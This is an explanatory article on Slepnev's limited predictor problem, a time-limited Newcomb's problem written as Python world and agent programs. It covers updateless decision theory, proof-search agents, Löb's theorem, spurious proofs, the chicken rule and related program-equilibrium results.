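# The limited predictor problem: finding one agent program that solves a family of time-limited Newcomb problems

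## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that can run out of time

The limited predictor problem (LPP) is a variant of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in decision theory in which a player chooses between boxes whose contents depend on a prediction of that choice. In the LPP, the player and the predictor are both computer programs. The predictor simulates the player for up to a fixed number of steps to forecast its choice. If the simulation does not finish in time, the predictor defaults to the prediction that costs the player a million dollars. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev described the problem on the forum LessWrong in March 2012 and gave much of the credit to Wei Dai, whose decision theory he was trying to make precise.

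Slepnev wanted a program that could read a description of the problem, reason about it, and find the better action before the predictor ran out of time. The difficulty is easier to see after looking at the original problem and how he and others turned it into code.

### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick wrote the first paper about it. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Martin Gardner printed Nozick's restatement for the readers of *Scientific American*. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the second box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The being has already put the million in the second box if it expected the player to one-box, or left that box empty if it expected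 the player to two-box. The player knows all of this.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing rests on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever way the player chooses, one-boxing yields p × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxing yields p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000. These averages are equal at p = 0.5005, so for a player who values every dollar equally, the argument favours one-boxing even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss.

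The argument for two-boxing is that the player's choice can't affect whether the million is there, because that is settled before the player chooses. Taking both boxes therefore brings $1,000 more in either case. The player gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not.

Many of Gardner's readers objected that this second argument ignores the statistical link between the choice and the contents of the box. Nozick had already rejected this reply in his paper, because a statistical link need not be an influence. He imagined a man who does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also gives its carriers a taste for scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player. Choosing baseball would be good evidence that he lacks the gene, but it would not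 protect him from the disease, and Nozick thought it absurd to give up the academic life for that evidence. He conceded that a clear case does not by itself settle a similar but harder one.

Gardner's column records that, of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 recommended taking one box and 37 recommended taking both. The rest proposed some way of cheating or rejected the conditions of the problem. Professional philosophers lean the other way, with 39.0% taking both boxes and 31.2% taking one in the 2020 PhilPapers survey.

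### A world that is a program

The dispute is partly about what a choice can influence, and in the human case nobody has specified how the predictor works. Writing the problem as a program does specify this. In his slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev wants a model of a decision to have two mathematical objects, a universe U and an agent A. Both should be deterministic, the description of U should contain the description of A, and A should know both descriptions in full and decide by reasoning about them.

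In the version that matters here, U is a *world program*. It takes no input, contains the whole decision problem, calls the *agent program* A somewhere inside itself, and returns a number, the utility, which in this case is the player's winnings in dollars. A returns an action, with 1 standing for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives Newcomb's problem in this form, in the programming language Python:

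```
def U():
    # Fill the boxes, according to the predicted action.
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    # Compute the reward, according to the actual action.
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

U calls A twice. The first call serves as the prediction and determines what goes into the second box. The second call is the player's real decision. Since A has no input and no source of randomness, both calls return the same number. If that number is 1, U returns 1,000,000, and if it is 2, U returns 1,000. U never returns the other two payoffs in the table, $1,001,000 and $0, because they require a mistaken prediction.

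Something odd has happened to the idea of a choice, though. U has no input either, so its output is a single fixed number, as fixed as the sum of 17 and 25. It makes little obvious sense to ask A to maximise a constant. Slepnev's answer was that A can still try, provided it is ignorant of the constant in the right way, and he illustrated it with a world program that calls A and returns 1 if A's answer is odd and 0 if it is even:

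```
def U():
    return A() % 2
```

An agent that reads these two lines can prove that an odd answer implies a utility of 1 and an even answer implies a utility of 0. It does not yet know which answer it will give, so it makes sense to return an odd number, and once it does, U() equals 1 and always did. Vladimir Nesov, who developed many of these ideas with Slepnev, describes the same situation in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) in terms of statements about the agent's own decision. The agent usually cannot work out in advance whether "A returns 1" is true, but it can make the statement and all its consequences true by returning 1.

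This is an illustration, not a definition. Slepnev admitted in a forum exchange that nobody had a rigorous account of what it means, in general, to maximise the return value of a program without inputs, and that he and his colleagues were still working through isolated cases. Part of the difficulty is that, in logic, a statement of the form "if A returns 2, then X" is true whenever A does not return 2, whatever X is. So for an agent that one-boxes, the statement "if the agent two-boxes, Santa Claus appears" is true, to borrow the example from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Comparing the action an agent takes with the actions it does not take requires some way to exclude such statements.

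An agent can choose by substitution instead of logic, but this fails when the world contains the agent in another form. The agent finds every place where U calls A, puts a 1 there, runs the result, does the same with a 2, and keeps whichever number came out better. A reader suggested roughly this under Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), an earlier post with the same kind of model, and Slepnev agreed that his own method added little to it in the simplest worlds. Nesov rewrites Newcomb's problem so that the predictor is a separate program, agent2(), which always computes the same output as the agent but may be written differently. Substitution then changes the player's action but not the prediction. With the prediction fixed, a 2 always beats a 1 by $1,000, which is the argument for two-boxing, so the agent takes both boxes and finds the second one empty. An agent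 that can prove that agent2() returns the same output as itself will not make this mistake. Nesov concludes that the agent should work out for itself where the world depends on its decision, even when the problem comes with an explicit list of such places.

To do that, the agent needs its own source code. A program cannot store a complete copy of itself as text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. The standard solution is *quining*. The program stores its own text with a gap where the stored text belongs, along with an instruction to fill the gap with the stored text. Following the instruction produces the full source. The same method gives A the source of U, which contains A. Slepnev remarked that A could equally well receive U's source as an input. The results are the same, and he left the input out only to keep the proofs tidy.

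A has the source of U, but it has to work out what U returns by reasoning about the text rather than running it. If A ran U, U would call A, which would run U again, and neither would ever finish.

### Proofs about programs, and updateless decision theory

The reasoning takes place in a *formal system*, which is a list of axioms and a list of rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite series of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. The usual system is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction.

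Peano arithmetic can prove things about computer programs, because a program is a string of symbols and one can encode any such string as a number. "Program X returns the integer Y" then becomes a statement about the numbers X and Y. Proofs are strings too, so "X is a valid proof of the statement Y" is also a statement about numbers. A program can go through proofs one after another and check them, including proofs about itself.

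Slepnev gave a small example of what this makes possible. Let P be a program that searches all possible proofs for one that shows that P itself returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. P stops and returns 1, even though nothing outside the search makes it return anything. This follows from Löb's theorem: if a system like Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. Here S is "P returns 1". From P's source code, Peano arithmetic can prove that if there is a proof of S, P will find it and return 1. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof of S, and P finds it.

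For the Newcomb program above, the useful proofs are much simpler. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* points out that "if A() = 1 then U() = 1000000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1000" both follow from the text of U, without looking inside A.

An agent that acts on statements of this kind is following a version of *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed. The agent works out which output of its own program would have the best logical consequences for the world, and gives that output. In Newcomb's problem the program's output settles both the prediction and the action, so the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-boxes. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent settles once on a plan, which may say different things for different observations, and does not change the plan when an observation comes in. The problems here involve no observations, so this feature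 does not affect them. Wei Dai left open how the agent works out the logical consequences. According to Nesov, he assigned the task to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". Slepnev replaced this module with a search for formal proofs.

The smallest complete example comes from Slepnev's slides, where the agent and the world are arithmetical sentences instead of programs. A is true if the agent says yes to an offer of chocolate, and U is true if the agent gets chocolate. The agent says yes if Peano arithmetic proves that saying yes leads to chocolate, and otherwise says no. If the world gives chocolate to those who say yes, the proof is immediate and the agent says yes. If the world instead gives chocolate only to those who say no, a proof that saying yes leads to chocolate would amount to a proof that the agent says no, but the agent would say yes if such a proof existed. So if Peano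 arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof, and the agent says no and also gets chocolate in this case.

### The predictor gets a time limit

None of this accounts for the time an agent spends reasoning. In the slides, Slepnev says he wants the correct decision, "never mind the reasoning cost". Reasoning time matters in the LPP because a correct decision that comes too late is worth nothing.

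The change to Newcomb's problem is small. The predictor runs a simulation of the agent and cuts it off after N steps. Any action that the agent returns within that time becomes the prediction. If the agent is still running at the cut-off, the predictor puts it down as a two-boxer. A step here is one elementary operation of whatever machine runs the programs, and N is the *time limit*. Slepnev gave the definition in words. In the style of the earlier program it looks like this, where `simulate(A, N)` runs A for at most N steps and gives back its action, or `None` if A is still running:

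```
def U():
    N = 1000
    # Predict the action by simulating A for N steps.
    prediction = simulate(A, N)
    if prediction is None:
        prediction = 2
    # Fill the boxes, according to the prediction.
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    # Compute the reward, according to the actual action.
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

If agent A runs for 400 steps and then one-boxes, the simulation finishes with 600 steps left, so `prediction` is 1 and the second box receives $1,000,000. U then calls A for the actual decision. A runs the same 400 steps and returns 1 again, so U returns 1,000,000.

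A slower agent might also one-box, but only after 5,000 steps. The simulation stops at step 1,000, before the agent has decided, so `prediction` becomes 2 and the second box stays empty. The actual call to A has no time limit, so A runs to step 5,000, returns 1, and gets only the empty box. U returns 0. The agent reached the same conclusion as the faster one, perhaps by better reasoning, but it gets less than an agent that two-boxes.

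| Agent's action | Finishes within N steps | Finishes after more than N steps |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor can therefore mistake a slow one-boxer for a two-boxer, which makes the $0 outcome of the original problem possible again. It never mistakes a two-boxer for a one-boxer, so no agent can win $1,001,000. In Nozick's version, the being similarly leaves the second box empty if it expects the player to choose at random. Slepnev compared the LPP with an older problem, agent simulates predictor (ASP), in which the predictor proves theorems about the agent instead of simulating it.

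A has U's source, which includes the line `N = 1000`, so A can determine exactly how long it has. But reading the source also takes steps. If N is 10, an agent that examines its situation at all will be too late, and Slepnev was willing to exclude values of N below some lower bound.

Above that bound, the agent still has to prove that it stops within N steps, which it did not have to do in the ordinary Newcomb program. If A two-boxes, the prediction is 2 whether or not the simulation finished, so "if A() = 2 then U() = 1000" still follows from the text of U alone. The payoff for one-boxing does not follow from that text alone, because it is $1,000,000 if A stops within N steps and nothing otherwise. A therefore has to prove a bound on its own running time, and the time it spends on the proof counts towards the limit.

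For the particular U above, an agent can avoid all this. The one-line program `return 1` finishes almost at once and collects the million without reading anything, so Slepnev asked for a single agent program that would also succeed on similar problems.

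## Why a solution must be one agent for many similar problems

The program `return 1` wins the basic LPP because its author read the description, saw that an agent that one-boxes quickly gets $1,000,000, and had the program return the number for one-boxing. The program itself doesn't compare any actions, and it would still return 1 if 1 meant leaving both boxes on the table.

Slepnev's post did not define a solution. A reader who was unsure what would count as one asked him whether it should be an agent program. Slepnev replied that it should, but that something as simple as `return 1` would not count. He implicitly wanted a single agent that solves every problem similar enough to the LPP. He left the list of similar problems open but gave two examples. In one, actions 1 and 2 are swapped, and in the other, the agent's source code has extra whitespace and comments that are missing from the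 copy the agent obtains by quining.

The requirement that one agent handle many problems predates the LPP. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev asked for an agent that maximizes the output of the world program U in many different worlds, without the agent's programmer knowing in advance what the world would look like. That condition already rules out `return 1`. If the agent receives the source of U as an input, its own code can stay the same across problems.

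The problems that one agent has to handle make up the *variant family* of the LPP. Slepnev's two examples test different abilities.

### Swapping the actions

In the first variant, 2 stands for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. The world program changes in three places:

```
def U():
    N = 1000
    # Predict the action by simulating A for N steps.
    prediction = simulate(A, N)
    if prediction is None:
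        prediction = 1
    # Fill the boxes, according to the prediction.
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if prediction == 2 else 0
    # Compute the reward, according to the actual action.
    return box2 if A() == 2 else box1 + box2
```

Here `return 1` takes both boxes. The simulation finishes immediately and predicts 1, so the second box stays empty and U returns 1,000. The program `return 2` gets $1 million, but would get only $1,000 in the basic LPP.

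A program that ignores U can't win both problems, because it returns the same number in each, and that number amounts to two-boxing in one of them, where it can get at most $1,000. To win both, an agent must base its answer on the text of U. It has to work out that returning 2 leads to a full box in one world and an empty box in the other, which is the reasoning that the author of `return 1` did for that program.

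### A copy with different text

The second variant keeps the boxes and the numbers the same but changes the agent's source text. If somebody adds a comment to a quining program but not to the text stored inside it, the program runs the same way, because computers skip comments, but the source it reconstructs lacks the comment. When the agent reads U, it finds a program that behaves just as it does but whose text doesn't exactly match the source it has for itself.

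An agent that looks for itself by comparing text can fail here. Suppose it uses the substitution method, trying out each answer in place of its own text in U, and the predictor's copy has a comment that the player's own call lacks. The agent then replaces only the call and takes both boxes, as it would with Nesov's `agent2()`. That second program could be quite unlike the agent, but a single comment is enough to cause the same failure. If every copy in U has the comment, the agent finds nothing to replace, and if it runs U unchanged, it never finishes.

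Game theorists know this weakness from programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players cooperates or defects. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

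Critch discusses a program called IsMeBot, which cooperates if its opponent is identical to itself and otherwise defects. He takes it from a 2004 paper by Tennenholtz, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea back to McAfee in 1984. If both players submit IsMeBot, the programs cooperate, and neither player has a reason to switch, since any other program would face defection and get at most 1.

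IsMeBot cooperates only if the two programs' texts are identical. Critch notes that if one player makes an irrelevant change, such as adding a comment, IsMeBot will defect against the changed program. If one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python, the two versions defect against each other and get 1 each instead of 2. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such games at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Daniel Filan more examples in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Adding a space also leads to defection, as does writing "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate" in place of "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". Two people who write their programs separately can hardly avoid such differences.

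Matching text can also produce false positives. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which some entries checked whether the opponent's program contained a particular word. The winning program, as he remembered it, contained such words and defected anyway. An agent in the LPP could make a similar mistake if it accepted near matches. The predictor might run a program whose text matches the agent's except for an added last line that swaps 1 and 2, so it would always return the opposite of the agent's output.

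### Recognising a copy by proof

Critch's remedy is a program that tests what its opponent does. This program, FairBot, searches for a proof shorter than k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length implies that two FairBots cooperate once k is large enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. The result extends to pairs of differently written programs, provided that each cooperates when it finds a suitable proof. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, FairBots also cooperate with a program of Oesterheld's that uses a different method, simulating its opponent.

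The same idea works for an agent in the LPP. Let A2 be the predictor's copy, which is A with added comments. An agent that reasons about U by looking for proofs can argue as follows:

1. Comments have no effect on how a program runs, so A2 goes through the same steps as A and returns the same number.
2. A stops within N steps, so A2 does too.
3. Suppose that A returns 1. Then A2 returns 1 before the simulation ends, and the prediction is 1.
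4. The second box therefore holds $1,000,000, and the player takes only that box, so U returns 1,000,000.

The result is the statement "if A() = 1 then U() = 1000000", which the agent needs to compare its actions. Step 2, the bound on the agent's own running time, is the hard one in practice. Step 1 is easy, and it is all the agent needs to recognise a copy of itself. The agent proves that two programs return the same number when its argument requires that fact, and never lists the places in U where it occurs.

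In a comment on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Nesov describes a world program U that doesn't contain the agent's own text. U calls `agent1()` and `agent2()`, while the agent knows its own source as `agent3()`. If the agent can prove that both are equivalent to `agent3()`, it decides as it would if U called `agent3()` directly. A comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* extends this to the whole world program. Even if someone scrambles U into a different program U′, the agent still wins as long as its formal system proves that U′ and U are equivalent.

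No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P, discards the result and returns 1. Q is equivalent to `return 1` exactly when P stops, so a program that decided equivalence could also decide, for every P, whether it stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs share or none has.

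Turing's result does not prevent an agent from proving that two particular programs are equivalent. A short proof exists if a copy differs only in its comments, spacing or variable names, but the proof may be very long if the copy reaches the same answer by a different method.

The agent can't base its decision on a complete record of its own run and the copy's run, even though such a record proves that their outputs are equal whenever both programs stop and return the same number. The record of the agent's run has at least one symbol for every step of that run. The agent would have to read all of it during the same run and still have a step left to return its answer, which is impossible because the run would have to be longer than itself. The agent therefore needs a proof that shows the two outputs are equal without first working out what its own output is. The posts don't discuss whether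 the agent could use such a record, but the argument that it can't only requires counting steps.

A search for proofs can also take vastly more steps than checking whether two texts are identical, which takes roughly as many steps as the texts have characters. Filan had entered a tournament with strict limits on the length and running time of programs, and he thought simple checks of the opponent's text were better than nothing for entrants who could not fit in anything smarter. The time limit N restricts an agent in the LPP in a similar way.

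Requiring proof can itself be too strict, as a related problem shows. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* concerns a program that accepts offers of chocolate and may also accept another program as its successor. It could accept only successors with the same source code as itself, but that rule is too sensitive to implementation details. It could instead accept any successor that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner, but then it would refuse an exact copy of itself. A program that acts on Peano arithmetic's proofs wins only if those proofs are trustworthy, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The agent in the LPP, by contrast, only has to prove that a copy returns the same number as itself, not that the number is a good one.

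### Three agents on five problems

Two more problems belong in the family, although neither is Slepnev's, and the comparison of agents below is not his either. In the first, the predictor's copy is too slow to finish:

```
def slow_copy():
    for i in range(5000):
        pass
    return A()
```

The loop only counts to 5,000, and then the copy does whatever A does. U is the same as in the basic LPP except that the predictor runs `simulate(slow_copy, N)`. With N = 1000, the simulation ends while the copy is still counting.

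The other addition is the basic LPP with N = 10, which leaves no time for reasoning of any kind.

Three agents face these problems. One is `return 1`. The text-matching agent uses the substitution method, looks for exact matches of its own text, and needs a few hundred steps when it finds all its copies. The ideal agent always works out correctly what U returns for each of its actions, taking its own running time into account, and needs 400 steps. It is included for comparison, and nothing so far guarantees that it can be written. N is 1000 except in the last row.

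| Problem | `return 1` | Text-matching agent | Ideal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LPP | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Actions swapped | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Comments in the predictor's copy | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor's copy too slow | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| N = 10 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

The text-matching agent passes Slepnev's first test. In the swapped world, substituting 1 gives 1,000 and substituting 2 gives 1,000,000, so the agent returns 2. It also returns 2 when the predictor's copy contains comments, but there 2 is the wrong answer. The second box is empty whether the copy also returns 2 or fails to finish.

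When the copy is too slow, the agent should take both boxes. The simulation never finishes, so the prediction is two-boxing whatever the agent does, and the second box is always empty. One-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000. The argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's original problem relies on the prediction being fixed, which is true here.

An agent has to establish both that the predictor's copy of it gives the same answer and that the copy does so in time. Suppose it correctly proves that `slow_copy()` returns the same number as A, and concludes from this that the predictor will foresee its choice. It will then one-box and get $0, because the predictor runs out of time before `slow_copy()` returns. The agent's own speed doesn't help, since the delay is in the copy.

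The text-matching agent does well on this problem only because the delay comes from a loop inside `slow_copy`. The loop remains when the agent substitutes a fixed answer for A, so the agent can calculate that the simulation will not finish. Suppose instead that the predictor ran the agent's unaltered text on a machine that takes a hundred steps for each ordinary one. The agent would replace the text with `return 1`, which finishes in time even on that machine, and would wrongly expect a million.

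It makes this mistake in the last row. With N = 10, the agent replaces its own text with `return 1`, runs the altered U, finds that the simulation finishes within ten steps, and one-boxes. But the real copy of the agent was still reading U at step 10, so the second box is empty and the agent gets $0. The ideal agent is also too late, but it detects this, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000.

### The lower bound on N

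With N = 10, `return 1` earns a thousand times as much as the ideal agent. This is luck, because if the actions were swapped with N still 10, it would get $1,000 and `return 2` would get $1,000,000. An agent that reads U from the beginning cannot tell these two problems apart in ten steps. Including such problems in the family would penalise agents for reading U at all.

Slepnev allowed a lower bound on N, which excludes problems where N is too small. The reader who had asked what a solution consists of suggested the bound, because every agent that does anything non-trivial would otherwise fail at low values of N. Slepnev agreed, and said he had originally wanted a program that solves the LPP for all N above a certain bound.

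A solution is an agent program A for which there is a number N₀ such that, in every problem of the family whose time limit N exceeds N₀, A gets as much as any agent program could get there. N₀ can depend on A, so a slower agent may have a larger bound. An agent that needs a trillion steps to think can still count as a solution if it succeeds for every larger N, but an agent that fails at arbitrarily large N cannot.

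A single number N₀ is probably too simple, though. Slepnev's second variant allows extra comments of any length. Suppose N₀ is 10,000, N is 20,000, and someone puts a million characters of comments before the line that fills the boxes. An agent that reads from the top will still be reading the comments when the simulation stops. Either the bound has to grow with the length of the rest of U, or the family has to exclude very long comments. Slepnev didn't discuss this in the short reply.

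### How similar is similar enough

Slepnev never said which problems are similar enough to the LPP to belong in the family. Similarity of text is a poor guide, because changing a single character can produce a problem that rewards agents for being slow. In the swapped version of U, the line that handles an unfinished simulation sets the prediction to 1, which now means two-boxing. If somebody forgets to change that line and leaves a 2 there, the predictor predicts that every slow agent will one-box. An agent that runs for more than 1,000 steps and then takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, while a fast agent can get at most $1,000,000.

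It seems better to group programs by what they do, but researchers on program games have also found this hard to make exact. Oesterheld told Filan that people want such programs to be indifferent to spaces and semicolons, though most of the literature leaves this robustness as an intuitive notion. A game theorist who saw a conference poster by Oesterheld's group found it strange that nobody had formally defined it. Filan pointed out that "If you're equal to me, cooperate, else defect" and "if you're unequal to me, defect, else cooperate" look like two spellings of one program, but each cooperates with itself and defects against the other, because "me" refers to a different text in each.

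Agents in the LPP are simpler in this respect, because each returns a single number once U is given. Two of them do the same thing if they return the same number and take the same amount of time.

A program can learn about another program's text even under a rule that forbids reading it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, define a class of programs that may use other programs only by running them. They considered letting programs in this class run an opponent on any input, but rejected this because of a case with three players. The first player runs the second player's program and gives it a text-comparison program as input. The second player's program runs this on the third player's program and chooses its action based on the result. The first player sees that action and so learns about the text of the third player's program.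 The definition therefore requires any program passed as input to be either one of the players' programs or a member of the class.

The size of the family matters too. If it contained only the basic LPP, the swapped version and a few versions with comments, a programmer could write an agent that deletes comments, checks which number fills the second box and returns that number. That agent would pass without working out any consequences, but it would be specific to the LPP's form. A family that contained every possible world program would have no solution. In the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev said that "all bets are off" if the world inspects the agent's source code or measures its cycles, since the world could then single out any given agent and penalise it. The LPP's predictor does measure cycles, up to N of them, so Slepnev was looking for a general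 agent for a kind of problem in which he had said, two years earlier, that no agent could succeed in every case.

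## Building an agent that decides by searching for proofs

The ideal agent in the comparison above always worked out correctly what U returns for each action. Slepnev's agents try to do this by searching, for each action a, for a proof of a *payoff statement*, which has the form "if A()=a then U()=u" for some number u. Once an agent has proved a payoff statement for every action, it returns the action with the highest u.

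The agent can search by brute force, checking every string of symbols in order of length. Nothing in its code refers to boxes or to the meaning of 1 and 2. In the ordinary Newcomb program, the agent finds a payoff of 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, so it returns 1. If somebody swaps the actions in U, it finds 1,000 for action 1 and 1,000,000 for action 2, so it returns 2. The programmer doesn't have to change the agent, because the text of U determines which payoff statements have proofs.

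*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that an agent considering an action should suppose that every instance of its decision process takes that action. The proof search does this for every copy that S can prove equivalent to A, without first locating the copies.

### A fixed limit on the length of proofs

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* searched all proofs up to a maximum length and took the action with the largest u it had found. It is not obvious that this works. If the agent returns 1, then "if A()=2 then U()=7" is true just because A()=2 is false, like the earlier statement about Santa Claus, and the agent might prove it and act on it.

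A reader of the post explained why this doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent one-boxes, but has found proofs that two-boxing pays $1,000 and that it pays $7. U returns only one number, so two-boxing would imply a contradiction. A contradiction implies everything, including that two-boxing pays $5 million. The agent acts on the largest payoff it finds, so it would have two-boxed, contrary to the assumption.

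This argument needs a limit high enough for the agent to find the proofs of both payoffs and the proof of the $5 million. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* objects that the programmer cannot tell from the world program how high that limit must be. If the agent instead searches without a limit until it has one payoff statement for each action, it may stop at a bad statement.

### Spurious proofs

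Slepnev used a very simple world program to study this danger:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

The agent should return 2 and collect $10. Suppose instead that it finds proofs of "if A()=1 then U()=5" and "if A()=2 then U()=0". It stops searching, returns 1 and gets $5. The statement about action 2 is true even though U never returns 0, because the agent returns 1 and so "A()=2" is false. A proof of this statement is a *spurious proof*, meaning a valid proof of a payoff statement that holds only because the agent doesn't take the action. The *intended proof* for action 2 uses the `else` branch of U to show that the payoff is 10.

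Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show in *Embedded Agency* that such a proof can exist before the agent has decided. Their agent searches for a proof of a statement that assigns a payoff to each action, with a higher payoff for action 1. If it finds one, it returns 1, and otherwise it returns 2. Let X be the statement "if A()=1 then U()=5, and if A()=2 then U()=0".

1. Suppose X has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it.
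2. X assigns the higher payoff to action 1, so the agent returns 1.
3. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is true because the agent doesn't return 2.
4. So if X has a proof, X is true. This reasoning uses only the source code of A and U, so the formal system can carry it out.
5. By Löb's theorem, X therefore has a proof.

The agent finds a proof of X and takes the $5. Searching for longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

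Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased the design against action 2, which their agent takes only by default. An agent that accepts any payoff statements and checks short proofs first would take the $10, because the intended proofs are very short here. But checking short proofs first doesn't protect an agent in general, because spurious proofs can also be short.

Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, he has a separate program supply the agent with a proof. The agent checks that the proof is valid and that it shows some action to be best, then takes that action. The separate program looks only for proofs that action 1 is best. By Löb's theorem it finds a valid one, which passes the agent's check, so the agent takes action 1 and gets $5.

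The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose the `else` branch runs a long computation before it returns 10. The intended proof for action 2 has to follow that computation, but a spurious proof doesn't need to cover the branch and can stay as short as before. An agent that prefers short proofs may then find the spurious one first. If the branch returned 0 instead of 10, the spurious proof could lead the agent to the right action, but for a reason unrelated to what U does.

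### The chicken rule

If the formal system S proves both that action 2 pays 0 and that action 2 pays 10, it also proves that the agent doesn't take action 2, because U cannot return two numbers. So if S has the intended proof, a spurious proof of a different payoff leads to a proof of "A()≠2". An agent that can prevent proofs of "A()≠2" is therefore also safe from these spurious proofs.

Nesov found a way to do this in 2011, which he described as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Under this *chicken rule*, the agent first checks whether S proves A()≠a for some action a, and if so, it immediately returns a. If S proved that the agent won't return 2, for example, the agent would return 2, and S would have proved a false statement. A *sound* system proves only true statements, so if S is sound, it contains no such proof. Having the rule in the agent's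 source code is enough to guarantee this, even though the agent never applies it.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines an agent without the rule. The agent can find out instantly whether S proves a given statement. For each action, it goes through a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one S proves for that action. In the $5-or-$10 world, suppose the list for action 1 starts with 5 and the list for action 2 starts with 0. If S proved A()≠2, it would prove every payoff for action 2, so the agent would keep 5 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and return 1. A proof of A()≠2 would therefore make A()≠2 true. By Löb's theorem, S has such a proof, so the agent takes the $5.

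Suppose both lists start with 10, the highest payoff. A proof of A()≠2 would make action 2 appear to pay $10. The agent would then take action 2, which would make the proved statement false, so a sound S has no such proof. This is the chicken rule in another form. Benson-Tilsen proved that, when the programmer knows only the possible actions and payoffs, starting every list with the highest possible payoff is the only order that guarantees that this type of agent takes the best action. Slepnev's 2010 agent had a similar safeguard because it acted on the largest payoff it found.

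Benson-Tilsen was not satisfied with the rule, because an agent that follows it seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its source code would keep the rule, and the rule does not carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a counterpart for those agents, in which they occasionally take every action at random so that no action is certain not to happen. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this can mislead an agent about what would happen if it took an action as a matter of policy. For example, a security guard who steals once, at random, may go unpunished, but an employer who could read the guard's source code would not hire one whose policy was to steal.

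### The agent with a halting oracle

To follow the chicken rule in full, an agent has to know that S has no proof of A()≠a of any length. No search can establish this, because there are infinitely many proofs to check. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* therefore gives the agent a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a program will ever stop. To find out whether S proves a statement, the agent uses the oracle to check whether a program that searches all the proofs in S for that statement ever stops. By Turing's theorem, no program can replace the oracle, so nobody can run this agent. It is meant to show what the right decision would be if finding proofs took no computation.

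One reader doubted that an oracle could answer questions about an agent that calls the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent asks only about programs that search for proofs, and those programs don't call the oracle. The statements they try to prove are about an agent with an oracle, so S needs some assumptions about the oracle. Slepnev thought it would be enough to assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

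The agent has three steps:

1. If S proves A()≠a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a number u such that S proves "if A()=a then U()=u". If some action has no such number, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u found in step 2.

Slepnev showed with two lemmas that this agent one-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb program.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "if A()=1 then U()=1000000" and "if A()=2 then U()=1000". As before, both follow from the text of U alone, so step 2 finds a payoff for each action.

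**Lemma 2.** S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S proved "if A()=1 then U()=42". By Lemma 1, S also proves that one-boxing pays 1,000,000, so S would prove A()≠1. The agent would find that proof in step 1 and return 1, so S would have proved a falsehood, which is impossible because S is sound. The same argument works for action 2 and for any other wrong payoff.

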